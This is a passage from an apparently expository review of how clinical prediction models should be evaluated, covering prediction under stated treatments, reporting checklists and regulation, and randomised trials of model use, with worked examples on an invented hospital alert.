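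TP in the formula must also count patients who would have the event without treatment. In the invented hospital, at the alert threshold of 30%, net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 3/7 = 0.029 on records from before the alert. After the alert is switched on, treatment prevents half of the 80 deaths expected among flagged patients, and the patients it saves count as false positives. This lowers the calculated net benefit to 0.04 − 0.16 × 3/7 = −0.029, which is worse than the value of 0 for treating nobody.

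### What guidance and regulators ask for

The main reporting standard is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, developed it after two survey rounds, the second with 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. The checklist covers accuracy testing thoroughly. Researchers should report discrimination, calibration, clinical utility and performance in key subgroups. They should also report any recalibration, along with the updated model's results.

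Treatment appears in two places in the checklist. Researchers should give details of any treatments that patients received and how the analysis handled them, "if relevant", and should include treatments when describing the patients. No item covers whether the model was already in use when the data were collected. Another item covers differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, but not in treatment. A study of the invented hospital's alert could meet every item and still conclude that the model overestimates risk.

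Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting, and refer readers to a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging quality. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review that used the tool, lists 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it. The questions fall under participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis, with no separate heading for treatment.

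Regulators have focused on monitoring and controlled updates. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued ten principles of good machine learning practice. The last is that developers should monitor models in real use and manage the risks of retraining, such as overfitting, bias and drift in the data. None of the ten covers predictions that change treatment and so change the outcomes used to check them.

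The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans makes recalibration easier. A manufacturer can use its original application to describe future updates and the tests they must pass, then make those updates without applying again. If those tests compare predictions with outcomes under live use, the FDA could approve in advance an update that switches off a useful alert. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

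The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor those systems after sale. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The requirement on feedback loops does not cover models that never retrain, though they can change treatment just as much.

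### Accuracy as a first gate

Defenders of the accuracy view never claimed that accuracy proves benefit, which is a good answer to critics who point out that it does not. Van Calster and colleagues write in the 2024 guide that good discrimination and calibration do not justify concluding that a model can aid decisions about surgery. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as approval for clinical use. *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends establishing accuracy first and then drawing a decision curve, which gives only what *When impact trials are not feasible* calls the potential impact of a model. Trials have their own reporting guideline, CONSORT-AI.

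It is also worth testing accuracy before running trials because so many models have not been tested, and trials of all of them would waste money. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for an infection that affects dialysis patients, found none with complete calibration results, a prospective validation or a test of its effect on patients.

The weak point is the word "necessary". A model of untreated risk should fail if it is inaccurate before a hospital starts using it, provided few patients in the data received the treatment in question. Once in use, a model can fail the accuracy test because it is helping patients, as the invented alert does, and a harmful model can pass, as van Amsterdam and colleagues proved. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that helpful models can appear to fail, calling the problem "particularly difficult". They advise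 continued monitoring and updating, but don't give a way to distinguish this problem from ordinary drift.

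## The case for predicting risk under a stated treatment

Nobody can check a predicted risk of 20% without knowing which treatment it assumes. Advocates of the intervention view, including Nan van Geloven, Ruth Keogh, Matthew Sperrin, Vanessa Didelez and Miguel Hernán, therefore argue that a model meant to guide the use of a treatment should estimate a patient's risk with and without it. The idea is older than the methods for making these estimates. In the 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine* version of *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven and colleagues trace it to a 1987 article by Hilden and Habbema, who wrote that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

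### The quantity to estimate

Let Ya stand for a patient's potential outcome under treatment a: Y1 with the treatment and Y0 without it. The target is

P(Ya = 1 | X = x)

Risk under a stated treatment is the probability of the outcome if a patient with characteristics x received treatment a, whatever doctors did in the data. Setting a to 0 gives the untreated risk. An estimate of this quantity is a prediction under intervention. Some researchers call it a counterfactual prediction, but Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) avoid that name in *Risk-based decision making* because the outcome has not happened yet when the doctor makes the prediction.

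An ordinary model with treatment among its predictors instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a), the risk among patients with characteristics x who actually received treatment a. This equals the risk if patients with characteristics x were given a, provided that nothing else that affects the outcome influenced who got treated among patients with the same x. Randomisation meets this condition on average, but doctors' choices usually don't.

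Van Geloven and colleagues prefer to estimate the risks with and without treatment, rather than only the treatment's effect, because sometimes one of the two risks is enough to decide. If the untreated risk is very low, the patient may not need the treatment, however well it works. If the risk is high even with treatment, the patient may prefer not to be treated. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) describes another use for such predictions, when a hospital wants to adopt a model from a place where doctors treat patients differently.

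### How ordinary models miss it

Suppose 1,000 people have identical inputs to a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes, but half of them once had high blood pressure, which isn't one of the inputs. Without a blood pressure drug, 20% of that half and 8% of the others would have a heart attack or stroke. The drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. Doctors gave it to 80% of the people with past high blood pressure and 20% of the others.

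| Past high blood pressure | On the drug | Events | Not on the drug | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| No | 100 | 6 (6%) | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 66 (13.2%) | 500 | 52 (10.4%) |

If nobody took the drug, 140 of the 1,000 would have an event (14%), and if everybody took it, 105 would (10.5%). The model is fitted only to the bottom row, where the people on the drug do worse. Van Geloven and colleagues call the resulting misreadings "causal blind spots" and find them in each of the usual ways of handling treatment.

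Developers may ignore treatment altogether, which here gives 118 / 1,000 = 11.8%, the risk under current care. A low risk of this kind may be low only because of good care, as with QRISK3 and probably with the Pittsburgh asthma patients. A high risk seems to call for more aggressive treatment, but the model doesn't estimate the risk under that treatment, so a doctor can't tell whether it would help. Developers also rarely define "current care" well enough for a doctor to know what would count as more aggressive for a particular patient.

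Developers may instead drop the treated patients, but in the example this gives a risk of 10.4% when the untreated risk is 14%, because the remaining patients are healthier than those whose treatment is in question. Dropping patients who start treatment later adds another error. Someone who has a heart attack in the first month has no time to start the drug and stays in the data, while someone who stays well for five years and then starts it is dropped.

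The opposite restriction, to treated patients only, is common in intensive care. In a review of models for patients on ECMO (a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body), all 58 studies used only patients who had received it, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it. EuroSCORE's developers likewise used only patients who had heart surgery, so its predictions may not hold for people whom surgeons would have turned down. Some have nevertheless suggested using it to decide whether to operate.

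The remaining option is to add treatment as an ordinary predictor, but van Geloven and colleagues show that this fails in several ways. The first is confounding by intervention, which epidemiologists usually call confounding by indication. It probably explains the PREDICT example, in which changing only a woman's medication entry to "no" lowered her predicted risk. Excluding treated patients doesn't help, because a model fitted only to people not on medication would give about the same lower risk.

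How patients were selected for the data can also make predictions misleading. Several models of patients with heart conditions gave obese patients a lower risk of death than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without being obese probably had some other cause, perhaps genetic, that may be more dangerous. Obesity among heart patients may therefore indicate that the more dangerous cause is absent, but gaining weight would not remove that cause.

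A model can also adjust for a consequence of the treatment or habit in question. In an analysis of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers after adjustment for respiratory disease and other factors. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so adjusting for it hides part of the harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

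### When treatment can start later

Many treatments can start at any time, so the definition has to cover a whole course of treatment. Let a be a sequence (a0, a1, a2, …) with one entry for each hour, month or year after the prediction. The quantity is still P(Ya = 1 | X = x), but the sequence can take many forms:

- never start: (0, 0, 0, 0, …);
- start now and continue: (1, 1, 1, 1, …);
- start later, for example in the third period: (0, 0, 1, 1, …);
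- start when a measurement crosses a limit, so that each entry depends on the patient's condition at the time;
- don't start now, then follow usual care: (0, A1, A2, …), where A1 and later entries are whatever doctors would ordinarily do.

Luijken and colleagues apply prediction under a stated treatment to women with high-risk pregnancies at the start of labour. The outcome is death of the mother or baby, or intensive care for either. A doctor could ask for the risk with an immediate caesarean, with vaginal delivery whatever happens, or with a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate stays below 110 beats a minute for three minutes or rises above 160. The doctor could also ask for the risk if the woman continues with vaginal delivery for the next hour and the staff then decide as they usually do. An hour later, the model would update the risk using new measurements, but only for women still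 in labour who have had no serious complication.

The last of these risks is closest to the actual decision, because nobody in a delivery room commits to vaginal birth whatever happens. But unlike estimates of the other three, an estimate of this risk holds only in hospitals where later decisions resemble those in the data.

### Building the model

With data from a randomised trial, developers could simply fit an ordinary model to each arm. But trials are often small, admit only certain patients and include people who stop taking the treatment. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) found two broad alternatives: taking the treatment effect from trials and the baseline risk from observational records, or estimating both from the records.

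The first approach fixes the treatment's coefficient at the trial value and estimates everything else from the records. In the invented example, trials show that the drug cuts risk by a quarter, so the developer looks for the untreated risk r that would produce the 118 events. Solving 500 × r + 500 × 0.75 × r = 118 gives r = 13.5%, or 10.1% with the drug. These figures are close to the true 14% and 10.5%, even though the model had no data on past blood pressure. They are slightly low because the calculation assumes that people on the drug started with the same risk as everyone else.

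This method needs the predictors, the outcomes, the dates each person started treatment, and a treatment effect from a trial that applies to the people whose risk the model will predict. The effect should also come from an analysis that adjusted for the same characteristics as the model, because odds ratios and hazard ratios change with the variables in an analysis even without confounding. Published trials seldom provide such an analysis.

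In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built and tested several models of this kind on the records of 4 million British patients, using half for each. Their example patient is Jane, a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicts that her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 17.68% with blood pressure drugs and 15.32% without them. When the effect of the drugs is fixed at the trial value, the predictions are 12.79% with them and 17.25% without.

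Jane takes the drugs, and three months later her blood pressure is 120. The model now predicts a risk of 11.05% with the drugs, because it counts their benefit twice, through the fixed effect and through her lower blood pressure. Her predicted risk without the drugs also falls, to 14.96%, although her untreated risk hasn't changed. Sperrin and colleagues fix this by always entering her blood pressure from before she took the drugs, which gives 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without them at both visits.

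That becomes impractical with many treatments, so Sperrin and colleagues also model treatments through their effects on blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. Fixing the effects of all three made calibration worse, increasing the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Their final model therefore uses an ordinary prediction for the patient's first visit and applies effects from published studies to any change after it. Jane's risk is 16.88% if she changes nothing, 12.64% with a statin, 15.20% if she loses five points of body mass index, and 10.74% if drugs bring her blood pressure down to 120. A doctor and patient would want to compare these risks, but the risks depend on the published effects. Many of those effects came from studies that did not adjust for the same characteristics, and the main tests of the model assumed that the effects were correct.

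The second approach estimates the treatment effect from the records too. One version models the outcome with the confounders included and then averages over them. In the example, a developer with data on past blood pressure finds untreated risks of 20% and 8%. Each group is half of the people, so the average is 14%. The same calculation for people on the drug gives (15% + 6%) / 2 = 10.5%. A doctor doesn't need to know a new patient's past blood pressure to use the result, but the developer needs it for the patients in the data, along with everything else that influenced both treatment and outcome.

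This is harder when treatment is given over time, because a patient's condition affects their treatment, which then affects their condition. *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,707 American veterans with HIV, of whom 994 died within five years. The researchers modelled how each patient's measurements, treatment and risk of death changed over time, then used the models to simulate outcomes for all 6,707 under three strategies: everyone starts antiretroviral drugs at once, everyone starts after an AIDS diagnosis or when their count of CD4 immune cells falls below 350, or nobody starts.

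An ordinary model built from the same records ranked patients about equally well under all three strategies, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.73. But it overestimated the risk of death when treatment started sooner and underestimated it when nobody started. New models fitted to the simulated data were well calibrated for each strategy. This result is limited because Dickerman and colleagues tested the new models on patients from the same simulations, so any important confounder missing from the records would have distorted both the models and the patients used to test them.

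Weighting, the other version, counts each patient 1 / p times, where p is their chance of getting the treatment they received. In the example, 80% of people with past high blood pressure got the drug, so those who took it count 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times each and those who didn't count 1 / 0.2 = 5 times each. For the others, the weights are reversed. The weighted events are 20 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = 140 without the drug and 60 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 105 with it, the correct totals for 1,000 people. Weighting needs the same confounders as outcome modelling. It also needs both treated and untreated patients of every kind, and it becomes unstable when either group is rare for some kind of patient, because a few people then have very large weights.

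*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* applied weighting to 2,974,812 British patients, 170,249 of whom started a statin during follow-up. Among patients who never started one, the odds of cardiovascular disease were about 12% higher than an ordinary model predicted and almost exactly what the weighted model predicted. This is only a rough check, because people who never start a statin are a selected group.

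Van Geloven and colleagues gave a smaller but more striking example in 2020. They used data on 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 59–62% if there were no transplants and 43% if doctors went on allocating kidneys as they had. The patient's chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. The 59–62% range comes from four methods, two of which used weights, so weighting made little difference. But the weights were based only on a score for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, which can't capture everything that decides who gets a kidney.

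### Does it change any decisions?

Predicting the risk patients would face without statins may change few treatment decisions. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) studied 1,678,727 people in England who were not taking statins at the start, and assumed that statins reduce risk by 25%, as seen in trials. Accounting for later statin use raised the average predicted ten-year risk at age 65 from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. Few people crossed the 10% threshold at which British guidelines recommend a statin, and the number of people doctors would have to screen to prevent one event hardly changed.

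The gap between untreated risk and risk under current care grows with the share of patients treated and the effect of the treatment. If a share s of similar patients go on to receive a treatment that cuts risk by a fraction k, and they are otherwise no different from the rest, the risk under current care is (1 − s × k) times the untreated risk. About 16% of the men in the English data started a statin, so if statins cut risk by 25%, the multiplier is 1 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.96, a reduction of 4%. Transplants reduce risk far more. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) used the records of 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver. It estimated that the average three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. When a donor liver becomes available, doctors could compare both risks for every candidate.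 A single risk under current care would mix the two in proportions set by past allocation, so it would be a poor guide to who should get the liver.

The case for models that predict risk under a stated treatment is strong where many patients receive a powerful treatment. It is much weaker for statins, even though many of the field's examples come from cardiovascular prevention.

### Vague targets, missing confounders and usual care

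Developers often leave unclear which risk their model predicts. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues described a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. The developers of five models stopped following patients at transplant, which implies that these models predict the risk of death without a transplant, but none of them explained this. Three models left out transplanted patients, three counted deaths after a transplant, and the other five were published without information on how transplants were handled. The proposed remedy is for developers to state the treatment, population, moment of use, outcome and time horizon before fitting anything. The 2025 paper suggests adding this to TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI.

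The target is harder to state for lifestyle changes. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise or illness, and these may affect the heart differently. Sperrin and colleagues assume that any two interventions that change a risk factor equally have the same effect through that factor, but they acknowledge that this needs testing and that it is unclear what "doing nothing" means for diet and exercise.

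Missing confounders are a more serious objection. Medical records often omit the reasons for a doctor's choice of treatment, such as how frail a patient seemed. Even basic measurements are often missing, and 83% of the patients in the 4 million records had no usable cholesterol result. Some statisticians have therefore advised researchers to "stick to this world" and predict only what happens under the care that patients actually get. Van Geloven and colleagues answered in 2020 that the intended use should decide which risk to predict, and that researchers can then test how much their estimates change if the assumptions are wrong. They added that ordinary predictions also assume treatment habits will stay the same, a strong assumption that nobody can test in advance.

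That reply is convincing for a model meant to guide treatment, because a hospital that installs one wants treatment to change. But it doesn't fill the gaps in the records. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) offers a partial solution for cases where developers have data on a confounder but the deployed model can't use it because collecting it is impractical or using it would be unethical. If nobody recorded the confounder, trial effects are the better option, since they came close to the truth without it in the invented example.

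Clinicians may also want the risk under usual care. A patient starting dialysis who asks about the future will probably want the 43%, which allows for the chance of a transplant. Advocates of the intervention view accept this. Van Geloven and colleagues wrote in the preprint of the blind spots paper that ordinary models could be used for psychological support and care planning, and in 2020 they suggested that developers estimate more than one kind of risk. They object to using the 43% to decide whether the patient needs a transplant.

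Even a correct pair of risks may not help patients if doctors ignore it or already make good decisions without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect many accurate outcome models to show no value in cluster randomised trials, and they favour prediction under intervention partly because its effect on decisions is easier to foresee. There is little evidence yet on whether they are right. *Optimizing Cardiovascular Risk Management in Primary Care Using a Personalized eCoach Solution* is the protocol for a study of the CARRIER project, which builds such a model into an online coaching programme. The study follows 100 apparently healthy people for six months and compares them before and after. It has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the coaching, or either from changes that would have happened anyway.

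## The case for randomising the use of the model

Advocates of the trial view treat switching on a model as an intervention, much like introducing a new drug. The model's value is then the difference between patients' outcomes when doctors have it and when they don't. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should start from that difference and work backwards to what the model should predict.

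Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an accurate model can harm patients when doctors act on its predictions. Their example model predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so a doctor might conclude that they won't live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy better than slower-growing ones do. Withholding it shortens these patients' lives, and the model still looks accurate because it predicted early deaths. Comparing doctors who have the model with doctors who don't would reveal the harm.

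### Silent running and before-and-after comparisons

In the invented alert example, two hospitals had identical records after the alert was switched on, although it saved 40 lives in one and none in the other. Running the model silently would show the difference between them. The model would run on live patient data, but nobody would see its output, so the patients it flagged would get ordinary care. Of those patients, 40% would die in the hospital where the alert works and 20% in the other.

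Silent trials also uncover practical faults. Joshi and colleagues mention that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants did worse in a silent trial than in development. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the data format had all changed. But a silent trial can't show what doctors would do with the predictions.

A hospital can follow the silent period with a live one and compare the two. This is cheap, but it mixes the effect of the model with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested alerts that prompted doctors to stop certain drugs in patients with acute kidney injury. The trial's combined outcome occurred in 16.8% of comparable earlier patients but in 26.8% of the control group, for whom doctors received no alerts. The trial ran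 during the covid-19 pandemic, when patients seem to have been sicker. Without a control group, researchers might well have attributed the increase to the alerts.

### Randomising patients, doctors or wards

Randomisation removes this problem because both groups receive care during the same months. In the simplest version, the software calculates every patient's risk but displays it for only a random half. The two groups will then have similar patients, and the trial needs fewer patients than one that randomises whole wards or hospitals. However, the same doctors treat both groups and may apply what they learn from the displayed predictions to patients whose predictions are hidden.

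Researchers can reduce this problem with a cluster randomised trial, which randomises doctors, wards or whole hospitals. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe a trial that randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated over 12,000 surgical patients in two years. Half of the doctors saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery. Randomising 79 doctors balances the groups less well than randomising 12,000 patients would, and outpatients made up 38% of the group with the model but only 27% of the control group. The control doctors also gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk, and Kappen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected ordinary expertise, contact with colleagues who had the model, or awareness of the study. If they ran the trial again, they would consider recording every doctor's habits before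 it began.

In a stepped-wedge trial, wards or hospitals start using the model one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. Each ward can be compared with itself before the switch, and the wards still waiting show what would have happened without the model. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in Brazilian cities, justifies this design partly on the grounds that clinics accept it more readily when all of them eventually get the tool. However, most of the data without the model come from early months and most of the data with it from late ones, so the estimated effect depends on how well the analysis removes trends over time.

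### When doctors learn from the alerts

Contamination occurs when patients in the control group receive some of the intervention. Suppose the invented hospital randomises its 200 flagged patients, displaying the alert for only half of them. After a few weeks the doctors recognise the kind of patient who triggers it and start treating half of the control patients too. Deaths among flagged control patients fall from 40% to 30%, while deaths among those with the alert stay at 20%. The trial then finds a benefit of 10 percentage points when the true benefit is 20, because the control patients also benefited from what doctors learned from the model.

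How often this happens is unclear. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that about one in eight control patients typically received the treatment under test. But in trials that randomised both clusters and individuals, the two methods gave similar effect estimates. In the kidney trial, the alerts worked about as well for doctors who had seen many as for those who had seen few, so there was no clear sign of learning.

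Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured contamination by randomising in two layers. They first divided doctors at a Chinese hospital into two groups. In the first group, a random half of each doctor's patients could use a medical chatbot before their visit. In the second, no patients could. Patients without the chatbot received similar care in both groups, so the first group's doctors had apparently not changed their habits. But only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, about one in twelve of the first group's patients, which may have been too few to change a doctor's practice. A hospital could test a risk model with the same design.

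Doctors' responses to a model can also change as they get used to it. For example, 40% of flagged patients might die when doctors have never had the alert, 25% when doctors see it for the first time, and 35% once doctors have seen so many alerts that they ignore some. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

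- The immediate effect is 25 − 40 = −15 percentage points.
- The habituation effect is 35 − 25 = +10 points.
- The global effect of having the alert throughout is their sum, −5 points.
- The skilling effect is what happens when doctors lose the alert after getting used to it. If 45% of flagged patients then die, it is 45 − 40 = +5 points, which suggests that the doctors have lost some of their own skill.

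A trial that randomises patients can't measure any of these properly, because each doctor switches between having the alert and not having it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" in which some doctors always have the model, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. In their simulations, this design removed the bias but gave less precise estimates.

### What a trial compares

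The nausea trial increased the use of preventive drugs without reducing nausea. Kappen and colleagues couldn't say whether the model was too inaccurate, the doctors had responded too little or the drugs were too weak, because the trial had tested all three as a package. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate the steps between a prediction and its effect. The doctor may or may not consult the model, and may or may not follow its recommendation. The patient may or may not then receive the treatment that the doctor chose. This gives five strategies that researchers might want to compare:

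| Strategy | Doctor consults the model | Doctor's decision | Delivery of the chosen treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| g0: no model | No | Own judgement | As in practice |
| g1: strict guidance | Yes | Always follows the model | Always |
| g2: doctor may modify | Yes | Own judgement, informed by the model | Always |
| g3: strict guidance, imperfect delivery | Yes | Always follows the model | As in practice |
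| g4: doctor may modify, imperfect delivery | Yes | Own judgement, informed by the model | As in practice |

The value of a strategy is the average outcome if doctors treated the whole population that way. An ordinary trial in which doctors make the final decision comes closest to comparing g4 with g0. Comparing g1 with g0 is less informative than it looks, because g1 also assumes that every patient gets the treatment the doctor chose. A hospital deciding whether doctors should be free to override the model would compare g4 with g3. Yang and colleagues don't rank the strategies, because a doctor who departs from the model may be correcting its mistakes.

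An overall adherence rate isn't enough to define a strategy. Yang and colleagues imagine two equally large groups of patients, all of whom the model recommends for treatment. The treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. If doctors follow the recommendation for 90% of the group that benefits and 50% of the other, overall adherence is 70%. If the two rates are swapped, overall adherence is still 70%, but 4 more patients in every 100 have the bad outcome.

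Researchers who have only hospital records often check how many patients got the treatment that the model recommended, but a match does not show that anyone followed the model. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital already treated 150 of the 200 high-risk patients on their own judgement and none of the other 800. Their treatment would match the model's recommendation for 950 of the 1,000 patients, or 95%, even if the model had never been switched on. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because a doctor may have followed the model and ordered a drug that the patient then refused.

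If a hospital hasn't introduced the model, its records show only care without it. If it has introduced the model but doesn't log each use, the records may mix patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't. A log helps, but Yang and colleagues point out that an entry showing that the recommendation appeared on screen does not prove that the doctor considered it. They want hospitals to record the doctor's intended treatment, what the patient received and the reasons for any difference. These records would also make a randomised trial easier to interpret.

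### Showing random predictions

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcomes differ, the predictions must have influenced them, since nothing else separates the groups. Researchers can do this while collecting data, before they have built a model.

This test is narrower than a trial of the model. A difference in outcomes shows that predictions affect them, but not that a real model would direct treatment to the right patients. The main version also assumes that predictions have a similar effect on everyone. Suppose a "high risk" label in the invented hospital always leads to treatment, which lowers the risk of death from 40% to 20% for the 200 sickest patients but raises it from 5% to 10% for the other 800. The death rate would be 12% with either label,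 so the test would find no difference, although alerts for only the 200 sickest would save 40 lives. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects vary in this way, a negative result can't show that predictions have no influence.

### How many patients a trial needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for the number of cases. Let p0 and p1 be the death rates in two groups of N patients each. The chi-squared test measures how far the deaths in each group are from what both would have at the average rate. If chance played no part, its statistic would be

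χ² = 2N(p0 − p1)² / [2(p0 + p1) − (p0 + p1)²]

With the usual 5% significance level, researchers call a difference significant when the statistic exceeds 3.841. Setting χ² to that value and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(p0 + p1) − (p0 + p1)²] / [2(p0 − p1)²]

Suppose a model lowers the death rate from 12% to 10%. The two rates sum to 0.22 and differ by 0.02, so N = 3.841 × 0.3916 / 0.0008, or about 1,900 patients per group.

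That number is too small for planning a trial. The expected statistic would equal the critical value, so about half the time the actual statistic would fall below it by chance and the trial would miss a real reduction. For an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, the standard calculation replaces 3.841 with about 7.85, which gives about 3,800 patients per group.

Randomising wards requires more patients than randomising individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, so the trial needs about 7,600 patients, or 76 wards, per group.

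If researchers can enrol only 1,000 patients per group, then even by the lenient formula they cannot reliably detect a fall from 12% to any rate above about 9.3%. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability".

Running the model silently in the control group can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, because it shows which control patients would have triggered an alert. In the invented hospital, where the alert lowers overall mortality from 12% to 8%, a trial comparing all patients would need about 880 per group for 80% power. A trial comparing only flagged patients (40% mortality against 20%) would need about 82 per group, which would mean admitting about 410 patients to each group. This works only if the alert doesn't affect the care of unflagged patients, for example by drawing nurses away from them. Contamination increases the number needed. If mortality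 among flagged control patients fell to 30%, as in the earlier example, the trial would need about 290 flagged patients per group instead of 82.

### The ethics of withholding a prediction

If a trial withholds a patient's risk score, the doctor may miss something important. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for patients whose scores a hospital withholds so that it can later retrain the model. They think withholding scores may be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, because the harm would probably be small and slow to appear, and family doctors have plenty of other information. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimate every 15 minutes, because an hour without an alert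 could kill a patient. They also think it would be wrong to ask such ill patients for consent.

Chislett and colleagues' objection assumes that accurate scores help patients, as they acknowledge. They also accept that when a model first goes into use, doctors may be in equipoise, meaning that they are uncertain whether it helps. This is a strong argument for running the trial at that point, when control patients get the same care as everyone got the month before and only the patients with the model take a new risk. Once staff rely on the alert, withholding it is much harder to justify, even if nobody has shown that it works.

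Randomising whole hospitals spares doctors from withholding a score from one patient and using it for the next, but Chislett and colleagues note that patients' care then depends on where they live. Asking for individual consent respects patients' choices, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating (2022)* defends withholding scores from some patients to retrain the model, because there is often no workable alternative and the harm to any one patient can be small. The second reason fails for sepsis, where the harm can be death.

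Showing random predictions is much harder to defend than withholding real ones. If doctors don't know that a prediction is random, the researchers are deceiving them, and a patient might lose a curative treatment because of it. If doctors do know, they will ignore it, and the experiment will measure nothing. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, add that random alerts would undermine trust in the system. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test may be unethical in some settings. They suggest that if the effects are subtle, the test is too costly or unethical, and researchers can't detect the effects another way, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all. For a hospital, a trial that randomises whether doctors see the real prediction seems better, and it also measures something closer to what the hospital wants to know.

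### Cost, and models that change during a trial

Since nobody can test every model in a large cluster trial, Kappen and colleagues suggest first using the model's accuracy and the known effects of treatment to estimate whether it could plausibly help. They then suggest a smaller study to check whether doctors make different decisions when they have the model. If they don't, a trial of patient outcomes is hardly worth starting.

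Researchers can also reuse an old trial of the treatment itself. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe averaging the outcomes of patients whose randomly assigned treatment happens to match what the model would have recommended. Repeating the calculation for another treatment rule shows which rule does better. This costs little, but it assumes that doctors always follow the model, so it estimates something close to strict guidance (g1) rather than what would happen on a ward. A cluster trial does measure what happens on the ward, but it can't directly check a prediction of risk under a stated treatment, because doctors still choose each patient's treatment for their own reasons.

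Another objection is that developers update models often, so by the end of a two-year trial the hospital may want to use a different version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* recommends fixing the version for the length of the study. The trial then tests a single version, but that version may be out of date by the time the results are ready. Joshi and colleagues suggest adaptive trials, which change as results come in, but doubt that such trials can keep up with the technology.

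Chen and Oberst show that an old trial can sometimes be used to evaluate a new version of a model. Suppose a trial compared an alert at a 30% risk threshold with no alert, and the hospital now wants to raise the threshold to 40%. Patients with a risk between 30% and 40% would no longer trigger an alert, and the control group shows how such patients do without one. Patients above 40% would still trigger one. If the new version is at least as accurate and doctors don't respond worse to a more accurate alert, the trial gives a lower limit on how well patients would do. If the hospital instead lowered the threshold to 20%, patients with a risk between 20% and 30% would trigger an alert, but no such patients received one in the trial, so it can't rule out either great benefit or great harm to them.

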